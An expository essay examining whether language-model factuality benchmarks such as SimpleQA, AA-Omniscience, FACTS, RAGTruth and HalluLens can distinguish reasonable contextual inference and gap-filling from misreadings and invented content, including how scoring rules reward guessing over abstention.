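# Can factuality benchmarks for language models tell reasonable inference from hallucination?

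## What hallucination, inference and underspecification mean

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or departs from the text the model is working from. Researchers count hallucinations with benchmarks, which are collections of questions or documents with a rule for deciding whether a response passes. The rule usually has only two outcomes, such as supported or unsupported, or right or wrong. Some responses fail because the model misread a document or made up a name. Others fail even though the model did roughly what a sensible person does with incomplete material, such as drawing a likely conclusion from a conversation, or guessing what a vague question meant and answering that. The question is whether factuality benchmarks can distinguish these inferences and guesses from misreadings and inventions, or whether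 they count them all as the same kind of error.

### Two examples

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, reproduce a short chat in which Greg greets Betsy with "Hi, honey" and tells her he has to stay late at work. Betsy asks what will happen with Johnny, and Greg asks whether she could pick him up. She says she can't because she is working long hours too, and reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days in the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary mentions a conflict over who will collect "their son Johnny". Neither Greg nor Betsy calls Johnny their son, and he could be a nephew or Greg's child from an earlier marriage. Still, a reader of the chat would probably make the same assumption as GPT-4.

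Ferracane and colleagues, who had people label errors in machine-written summaries, call this a circumstantial inference, one supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. Contextual inference is the broader term for a conclusion that a text makes plausible but does not state or logically imply. They defend such inferences using the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers leave out what the listener already knows. Two parents would have no reason to tell each other "Johnny is our son" if it were true, so the absence of that sentence is very weak evidence against the inference.

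An invented summary of the same chat might read, "Betsy agrees to collect Johnny, because Tuesday is her day." In the chat, Betsy refuses, and Tuesday is Greg's day. The summary is a misreading, an error about the content of the text. A reader can point to the line that refutes it, but no line refutes "their son".

The other example is a question with no document attached, "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use it to illustrate a question whose wording leaves open what it refers to. New York has a football team called the Giants, and San Francisco has a baseball team of the same name. A model that replies with only a year has chosen one of them without saying so. Supplying a missing detail in this way is gap-filling. The team the asker had in mind is hidden context, meaning that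 it appears in neither the prompt nor the materials of the grader, the person or program that marks the answer. A model can also abstain, for instance by asking which team the user means. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report in *Wrong with Confidence* that when models do answer, they rarely tell the user which choice they have made.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A model's statement is faithful if it agrees with the source text the model was given, and factual if it agrees with the facts, whatever the source contains. Most documents are mostly right, so checking for faithfulness and checking for factuality usually give the same result. The difference is easiest to see when a document is absurd. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, describes a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according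 to the document, and the model answers Paris. The table includes that answer and adds three others to fill the remaining cells.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the document** | "The Games took place in 2024." | "The Games took place on Mars." |
| **Unfaithful to the document** | "The Games took place in Paris." | "The Games took place in Cape Town." |

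The "Paris" cell is awkward because Paris is the correct host city but the wrong answer to a question about the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar but more realistic case, in which the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998. Whether this is desirable depends on the task. A summary that silently corrects its source can mislead a reader who needs to know what the source contained, but the correction helps someone who only wanted the date.

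Authors disagree about what counts as "hallucination". Bang and colleagues reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they would call the answer outdated but not hallucinated, since it is consistent with the training data. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) counts both problems as hallucination, under the names "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". By that definition the Tokyo answer would be a hallucination, because it conflicts with the facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that differences in results across benchmarks therefore partly reflect different definitions. The wide sense,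 which covers both unfaithful and non-factual statements, is more useful for comparing benchmarks, provided one checks which of the two each benchmark measures.

Neither running example fits the table well. A grader can't look up who Johnny's parents are, so they can't check "their son" for factuality and can judge it only against the text. The Giants example has no source document, and its facts are easy to look up, but only after someone has decided which team's record to check.

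### Contradicting the source and adding to it

The lower row of the table also includes two kinds of unfaithful statement. "Paris" contradicts the document, but a statement can be unfaithful in a milder way, by adding something the document doesn't mention.

This distinction comes from work on automatic summaries. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word "hallucination" was already used in machine translation for a translation unrelated to its source sentence. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied it to any span of words in a summary that the input document does not support, and divided such spans into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor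 of London named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, but a model's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. Another model's summary of the same article correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article does not mention the year. The journalist's own one-sentence summary, which served as the reference for the test, contained the same unsupported year.

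*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, in the form that most later work repeats. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, as when the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. The source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic output, which the survey notes may well be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, still presents this split alongside the one between factuality and faithfulness.

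Under the 2022 wording, contextual inference counts as extrinsic hallucination, because the chat neither states nor rules out that Johnny is the couple's son. The invented summary, in which Betsy agrees to go, is intrinsic. The extrinsic category is too mixed for this distinction to separate misreading from reasonable inference. It includes "their son", which the conversation makes likely; "2016", which came from background knowledge and happened to be right; and "Nigel Goldsmith", a name that a third model gave the candidate with no apparent basis in the article.

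Early evidence suggested that few extrinsic hallucinations are harmless. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous. The systems were small by present standards and tended to invent names, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current models' additions are wrong. It does show why benchmark builders came to treat unsupported additions with suspicion. Maynez and colleagues still argued that a summariser may draw on background knowledge if the resulting summary is better and factual.

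The labels are also widely used without a fixed definition. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, redefines both, using "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" for content that the input either contradicts or fails to support. Under those definitions, "their son" could count as intrinsic, like the misreading. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and any information that a reader can infer from the document, so if "their son" counts as inferable, it is not a hallucination of either type.

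### Strict and loose entailment

Much depends on what "infer" means. The technical notion is entailment. In its strict sense, one text entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. If Betsy has to work long hours today, as she writes, then somebody has to work long hours today. Strict entailment supports little more than that. "Their son" is not strictly entailed, because every line of the chat could be true of an aunt, an uncle and their nephew.

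Work on language technology often uses a looser sense of entailment, in which a person who reads the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true. "Their son" probably passes this test. The looser test is closer to how people read, and without it a summary could hardly do more than paraphrase. GPT-4's summary of the chat contains other things that nobody wrote. According to the summary, Johnny has to be picked up from kindergarten, but Betsy mentions only Greg's "days in the kindergarten", which could in principle be days on which he works there. Neither of them mentions that today is Tuesday either, though her reminder would be pointless otherwise. When Ferracane and colleagues present the example, they comment on "their son" but not on the kindergarten. That seems right for ordinary reading, but strict entailment gives no reason to treat the two differently.

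The looser test's "most likely" needs a cut-off, even if only a rough one, below which a statement counts as a hallucination. It is not obvious whether "their son" should have to be 60% likely or 95%. To estimate that likelihood, graders also need knowledge from outside the text, such as that couples call each other "honey" and that adults who split the kindergarten run are usually the parents. Two careful graders with different expectations could therefore agree on what the chat says and still disagree about the label.

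Entailment is useful in practice because programs can estimate it. Maynez and colleagues found that automatic entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than standard word-overlap measures did, and proposed them as a basis for automatic evaluation.

### Ambiguity and missing information

The Giants question raises a different difficulty, for which the literature uses "ambiguous" and "underspecified" interchangeably. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) distinguish the two most carefully in *QuestBench*. They divide answering a question into two steps. The first is to translate the words into a problem, which consists of variables, the constraints that connect them, the values already known, and a target to solve for. The second is to solve that problem. A request is ambiguous if its words can be translated into more than one problem, each of which is solvable. It is underspecified,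 in the narrow sense, if the problem is clear but can't be solved because a value is missing.

In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. The wording is clear, but the problem can't be solved because x₀ is unknown. Formally, a problem is underspecified exactly when the constraints and known values do not determine the target. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the same idea in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* by counting an answer as known if it is the same in every situation that remains possible. Janet may have started with five eggs or eleven, which would leave four or ten, so the answer is not known. The useful response is to ask for x₀.

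Huang, Zhang and colleagues add that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas nothing in the request shows that information is missing, and a model can silently fill in an assumed value. This seems too simple. A baseball fan in San Francisco may never notice that the Giants question has a second reading, and Janet's missing first number is hard to overlook.

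In these terms, the Giants question is ambiguous because it has two readings, each with a definite answer. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many goals Argentina scored in the World Cup. This is underspecified in the narrow sense, because the request is clear but the year is missing. But one could equally call it ambiguous, with a separate reading for every World Cup Argentina has played in. The label depends on how one writes the problem down, and everyday questions, unlike sums, can be written down either way.

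That may be why usage is so loose. Zhang and colleagues call both kinds of question "ambiguous". Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle call both "underspecified", and also apply the term to questions that leave open a perspective (did the First World War break out in the political or the military sense?) or a standard (what makes a smartwatch the "best"?). *It Depends* (2025) describes AmbigQA, a dataset named for its ambiguous questions, as a collection of underspecified ones, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses "underspecification" for both ambiguous statements and incomplete task descriptions. From here on, "underspecified question" means any question that lacks information needed to fix a single answer, whether that information would select a reading or supply a value.

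Filling such a gap is riskier than inferring that Johnny is the couple's son. The chat contains evidence about Johnny that a grader who has the chat can weigh, whereas the Giants question alone contains no evidence about the sport. A model that picks baseball can rely only on general expectations, such as which team people ask about more often, or on clues outside the question, such as the user's location or an earlier message about pitchers. Such a clue may make the guess very good, but a grader who sees only the question and the reference answer cannot know that.

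## How factuality benchmarks turn an answer into a score

### Short questions with an answer key

In most tests of short factual questions, the grader gets only the question, the response and an answer key. The best known is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. One of them asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

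Bang and colleagues list two measures based on these grades: the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models. The last column is calculated from the paper's numbers.

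| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

By plain accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although more than three quarters of its responses are wrong.

The grades don't record why a response differs from the key. Suppose the key to the Giants question is the football team's last playoff season. One model correctly gives the baseball team's last playoff season, another misremembers the football team's, and a third makes up a year. The benchmark grades all three as incorrect.

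Benchmark builders try to avoid the problem by excluding such questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 expert-level questions from the company Artificial Analysis. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or drops the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case from 2020, and it dropped a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price.

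Questions that pass filters of this kind can still leave gaps for a model to fill. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions chosen to reflect what many users want to know. Three annotators checked each question and answer, partly to make sure that only one answer was possible. One published question reads, in full, "cristian mijares record", and its answer key is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. A model has to work out that Mijares is a boxer, that "record" means his results in the ring, and that the user wants the total to date. These gaps are easy to fill, and the benchmark rewards a model for filling them as the annotators did. In TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions, Bang and colleagues found an answer key that fills a gap in a less obvious way. The question asks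 where in Asia weed is legal, and the key covers only recreational use, which the question doesn't mention.

Graders also accept answers that leave out details a reader can infer. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader say to accept "San Francisco" where the key is "San Francisco, California", and "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife. They make no similar allowance for questions that leave something out, presumably because the question filter should already have caught them.

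### Penalties for wrong answers

FACTS Parametric keeps SimpleQA's three grades and adds a fourth, "unknown", for when the grader can't determine whether the response matches the key. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each response three times, and the benchmark averages the results. Its main measure is still accuracy, so a wrong answer lowers the score no more than an abstention. In the December 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5, at 57.0% against 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 64.3% against 58.2% for o3. Gemini 3 Pro led on both measures, with 76.4% and 77.6%.

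AA-Omniscience does penalise errors. Before each question, the prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A correct answer therefore earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and an abstention or partially correct answer earns nothing. Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested for the launch in November 2025, only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%, compared with 39% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Of the questions GPT-5 did not get fully right, it answered 81% incorrectly and abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the rest. Its incorrect answers made up about 49% of the whole test, so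 its score was about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the measure.

Because of the penalty, it matters which responses count as attempts. Requests for more context count as abstentions, and so do some hedged answers. One example in the grader's instructions concerns the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge, which the answer key credits to Carl Ginet. The sample response begins with an admission of ignorance, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions grade this as not attempted, so it scores the same as silence, even though it gives the reader two candidates, one of them correct. If the model had answered only "Alvin Goldman", it would have lost a point.

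### Answers checked against a supplied document

When the model works from a document, the grader can read it too, and so has much of the context that would otherwise be hidden. For example, one request in FACTS Grounding, another of the four Google tests, is "What did the first circuit conclude?" The question is clear only with the accompanying document, which compares how American federal courts have interpreted a law on medical marijuana prosecutions. The harder problem for the grader is then how to treat statements that go beyond the document.

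*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) records such statements in unusual detail. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model writes its answer from them. The dataset contains 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, or summarised news articles. Annotators marked the exact words in each response that they considered hallucinated and gave each span one of four labels.

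| Label | In the source | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The best ultrasound pictures are at 24 to 30 weeks | The best pictures are at 20 to 32 weeks |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | The happy hour is "amazing" | Happy hour is daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

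The conflict labels cover misreadings. Contextual inferences fall under subtle baseless information, which by definition includes inferred details and assumptions based on common norms. This label also covers much worse additions, such as the invented opening hours in the table. A customer who relied on them might find the bar closed. In Niu and colleagues' second example of the label, a recipe for mashed potatoes says to stir in onions, cheese, salt, pepper and bacon, and the model writes "cooked onions" followed by the rest of the list. Most cooks would make that assumption, at least about the bacon. The phrase "their son" in the summary of Greg and Betsy's chat would probably get the same label.

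Niu and colleagues also counted additions that may well be true, such as a restaurant's accepting credit cards, as hallucinations if the source doesn't mention them. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that systems of this kind usually instruct the model to keep to the documents. But they gave these spans an extra tag, "implicit_true", so that users with other needs could leave them out. The tagged spans make up 1,928 of the 14,289 in the headline figure, or 13.5%. Based on their counts, the share is 29% in question answering, 10% in the business descriptions and 8% in the news summaries.

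The tag is still a poor guide to inference, because it records whether an addition may be true, not whether the source makes it likely. A local official's name that the model learned in training can get the tag even if nothing in the article suggests it, while a sensible inference that turns out to be false would not.

A second tag marks spans where a model misread a blank value. In the business data, "null" means that the information is missing, but models often took it to mean "no" and wrote, for instance, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues counted this as hallucination because the data elsewhere uses "False" or "No" for a negative. The choice is defensible, and it accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans in the business descriptions.

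Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. Niu and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same spans. They told the models that baseless information is content the source neither substantiates nor allows one to infer, but the annotators' label expressly includes inferred details. A model that followed its instructions exactly would therefore not flag the cooked bacon, and would lose points for missing it.

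The summary figure omits most of this detail. Niu and colleagues report that 43.1% of the responses contain hallucinations. Each of these responses counts equally, regardless of the number or type of marked spans it contains.

The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that publishes only an overall hallucination rate for each model. Models summarise news articles, and Vectara's own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks whether each summary is consistent with its article. In December 2024, according to Bang and colleagues, the hallucination rate was 1.5% for GPT-4o, 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.8% for a small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2B. Vectara keeps updating both the articles and the classifier, so rates from different dates are not comparable. Because the classifier checks consistency with the article, a true addition can count against a model. The rate doesn't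 show how many failures were additions and how many were contradictions.

FACTS Grounding, now in its second version, uses longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. The prompt writers were also told to avoid anything that required expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of an author's intent. That removes many, but not all, of the cases in which a good answer would have to infer something. For example, one user who has read about window-cleaning robots asks what they mean for the people who do those jobs now, and a useful answer will probably include a conclusion that follows from the document but isn't stated in it.

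The second version kept the prompts but replaced the language models used as judges. In results Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and o3 36.2%. The suite's overall score averages its four tests, so it combines faithfulness to a document with factual recall. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall with 68.8% because of its results in recall and web search, although it was less faithful to documents than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

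### Long answers split into single claims

A biography can contain dozens of statements, so a single verdict on the whole text would not show how many are wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a machine-written biography into single facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, searches the web for evidence and covers more topics. It also measures how much a response contains, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by writing one correct sentence. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could in principle confirm.

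LongWiki, the long-answer test within HalluLens (2025), builds on all three. A language model extracts the claims from a response. A program finds the five most similar passages on the relevant Wikipedia pages, and the language model then decides whether those passages support each claim. If a response contains *N* claims, of which *S* are supported, the scores are

precision = *S*/*N*, recall@32 = *S*/32 (at most 1), F1@32 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

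A response with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 (16/20). Its recall is 0.50 (16/32), because by convention a full answer should contain 32 supported claims. These give an F1 of about 0.62. GPT-4o had the best results of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested, with an average precision of 71% and an F1 of 76%.

The method works only if each claim means the same on its own as it did in the text, which is not always true. Bang and colleagues illustrate the extraction step with a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which "features a similar chrysanthemum design, but it is smaller" and has a white background and a square shape. They extract three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. "Similar" and "smaller" compare the flag with something described earlier, and the extraction drops the comparison because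 that referent is missing. If the chrysanthemum were actually larger, all three claims could still be supported, and the error would not affect the score.

Hedges can disappear in the same way. Suppose a summary of Greg and Betsy's chat mentions "Johnny, presumably their son". The obvious claim to extract is that Johnny is their son, which drops the hedge. The grader then marks the model down for a certainty that wasn't in its summary. If the extraction keeps "presumably", the grader has to choose a cut-off for how much evidence justifies a presumption.

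Checking claims one at a time also doesn't show whether they answer the question the user had in mind. An accurate account of the San Francisco Giants' playoff history would have perfect precision even if the user had meant the New York Giants football team.

### Why HalluLens separates hallucination from factuality

Bang and colleagues' narrow definition of hallucination, as inconsistency with the model's input or training data, has practical reasons behind it. Judging hallucination requires only what the model had access to, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority, and authorities can be out of date or disagree. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. A model that abstains when it is unsure will hallucinate less but know no more, while a search tool supplies new facts. A benchmark that mixes the two problems can't show which remedy worked.

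HalluLens uses some questions whose answers should be in the model's training data and others whose answers can't be. For PreciseWikiQA, a program generates a new set of 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that nearly every model has trained on it. Abstaining on these questions therefore counts as a "false refusal". Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% of the questions and got 27% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Another test uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop with an invented name, and abstaining is the right response.

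The definition handles ambiguous questions well. If the training data covers both teams called the Giants, a correct answer about either one is consistent with it, so neither answer is a hallucination, whichever team the user meant. But outsiders can't search a model's training data for every answer, so PreciseWikiQA compares the response with a single key taken from Wikipedia and counts both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. A correct answer about the team the key doesn't cover would fail, as it would in SimpleQA. Bang and colleagues rely on the question generator to prevent this, requiring questions specific enough to answer without further context.

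### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The *Nature* paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, makes an argument about incentives. Suppose a model assigns its best answer a probability *p* of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version that holds whatever the model's beliefs about what the grader will accept. As long as some answer must be correct and abstentions always earn 0, abstaining is never the best choice.

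Developers choose and tune models partly by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would do little to reduce the incentive to guess, so the main benchmarks need to change.

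The traditional correction is to subtract points for errors. If an error costs *L* points, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than an abstention's 0 only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side *t*. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive without negative scores. A 3-point penalty for errors corresponds to *t* = 0.75, so an abstention earns 0.75 points and a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% sure. SimpleQA's accuracy measure corresponds to *L* = 0 and *t* = 0, and the AA-Omniscience Index to *L* = 1 and *t* = 0.5.

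No single value of *t* suits every use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which add the scoring rule to the question so that the model can adjust. GPT-5-mini, for example, left 63.2% of the questions unanswered on ordinary SimpleQA, but only 1.5% when the prompt included the rule that only correct answers earned credit and an instruction to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's with the same prompt.

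The main experiment tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a simple safeguard. Kalai and colleagues ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, its final response is the first answer, and otherwise it is "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

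| | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

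The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, shown in the first column. But it also reduces the share of questions answered wrongly (the first column minus the second), from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removed about two thirds of these models' errors.

With the rule stated, the safeguard improves every score. The gains in the third column show that a developer can adapt the safeguard to a known rule, not that abstaining raises accuracy. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining has no benefit, and the model instead picks the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were badly overconfident. Even with the rule stated, they scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

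### Scoring replies to "What does PGGB stand for?"

Kalai and colleagues open their paper with this question, which they put to three chatbots in November 2025. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. ChatGPT said the meaning depends on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. All three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues write that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context.

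PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television body included in a diagram in the paper, or the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program. The table shows how five possible replies would probably score if the answer key is the Production Guild. The last column assumes that the grader can find web pages about both the guild and the program.

| Reply | SimpleQA grade | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience | Abstention worth 0.75 | Claims supported |
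|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect Guard Group Buy." | Incorrect | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| "Production Guild of Great Britain." | Correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "If you mean the film body, Production Guild of Great Britain." | Correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "If you mean the genomics program, PanGenome Graph Builder." | Incorrect | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| "Where did you come across it?" | Not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | No claims |

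Stating an assumption doesn't change the score in any column. The guild reply gets the same score with or without "if you mean the film body", although a geneticist could tell only from the longer version that the answer is not for them. The reply about the genomics program is true and states its assumption, but it scores as badly as "Perfect Guard Group Buy" under every rule that uses the key. It gets full marks when its claims are checked against the web, but it would get them even if the user obviously worked in film. Small changes in wording can also matter. "I don't know which you mean, but it could be the Production Guild" would probably count as an abstention in AA-Omniscience, like the reply about the fake barns.

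Adding a source document would change the scores again. If a contract for a film shoot used the letters without spelling them out, "Production Guild of Great Britain" would be a good inference from context. Under RAGTruth's rules, it would still count as baseless information, though it would probably get the tag for additions that may be true.

The request for context is the only reply in the table that scores higher when abstentions get credit. Its score rises from 0 under plain accuracy to 0.75 when abstentions are worth that much. "I don't know" would get the same score, although a user who answers the request for context will probably get the right expansion in the next message. The benchmark doesn't count that benefit because it stops after the first reply.

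Open rubrics set the penalty for a wrong answer, but they don't give the model or the grader the user's intended meaning. A model that knows both meanings of PGGB and thinks each equally likely to be the intended one has a 50% chance of matching the key. A model that is certain the user means the film body but only half remembers its name also has a 50% chance. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, a guess is worth −1 on average for either model, and both should abstain. The threshold *t* doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty, although the first model needs to ask the user which meaning they intended and the second needs to look up the name.

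In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) sort the plausible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors, and the sorting depends on the prompt alone. In an earlier version of the paper, under the heading "Latent context", they describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They concede that such cases "do not fit our error definition", because what makes the answer wrong is in neither the prompt nor the response. They suggest extending the theory to include "hidden context" that the model doesn't see but that could be used to judge its errors. A benchmark built that way would need a record of what each user meant, which an answer key alone doesn't contain.

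## Arguments about whether the line can be drawn in principle

### Why speakers leave things out

Grice's observation that speakers leave out what their listeners already know comes from his maxim of quantity. Under this maxim, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Listeners expect speakers to follow it, so they can also learn from what a speaker leaves out.

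Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived." A reader concludes that some passengers died, because an author who knew that everyone had survived would have written "all". The sentence doesn't strictly entail this, since it would still be true if everyone had survived. Ordinary reading can also be stricter than logic, because the same expectations about what an author would write can lead readers to reject a logically sound inference. If 30 people died in a train accident, it follows that 27 people died, because 30 includes 27. But according to Korman and colleagues, the 2009 guidelines for one test of textual inference rejected that inference, presumably because readers take "27" to mean exactly 27.

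The second part of the maxim explains the gaps in Greg and Betsy's chat, and a little arithmetic shows how much such a gap matters. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that they are Johnny's parents. Suppose also that parents would spell this out in 1% of such chats, and that other people would never claim it. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a statement lowers the probability to

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 0.899,

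which is hardly a change. Silence counts for much more where readers expect a statement. If 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin and hospital letters mention the allergy 95% of the time, a letter that doesn't mention it lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.6%. A summary that added the allergy would be a far worse guess than one that added "their son", although neither source contains the added detail.

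New text can also cancel a reasonable inference, though not a strict entailment. Korman and colleagues quote a children's book in which a boy cuts down a tree's trunk to make a boat. The text then reads "And the tree was happy," followed by "But not really." A grader that checks claims against a few retrieved passages, as LongWiki's does, could therefore approve an inference that another passage cancels.

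Grice's maxim is a limited defence of models because it concerns what the addressee can supply, and a model that summarises a chat is not the addressee. Betsy knows who Johnny is, whereas GPT-4 has to work it out as an eavesdropper would. The model is the addressee of the Giants question, but the asker may overestimate what it knows. A fan could ask a friend the same question at a baseball game and be understood at once. The maxim explains why gaps are normal and why understanding a text involves filling them, but the text may not contain enough information to fill them correctly.

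### The dispute over textual inference

Long before large language models existed, researchers argued about how much a reader may add to what a text says. In 2005 the European research network PASCAL ran the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, in which programs read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first. Under the labelling rule, the first text in principle had to entail the second fully, but annotators could also accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)" (quoted in Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*).

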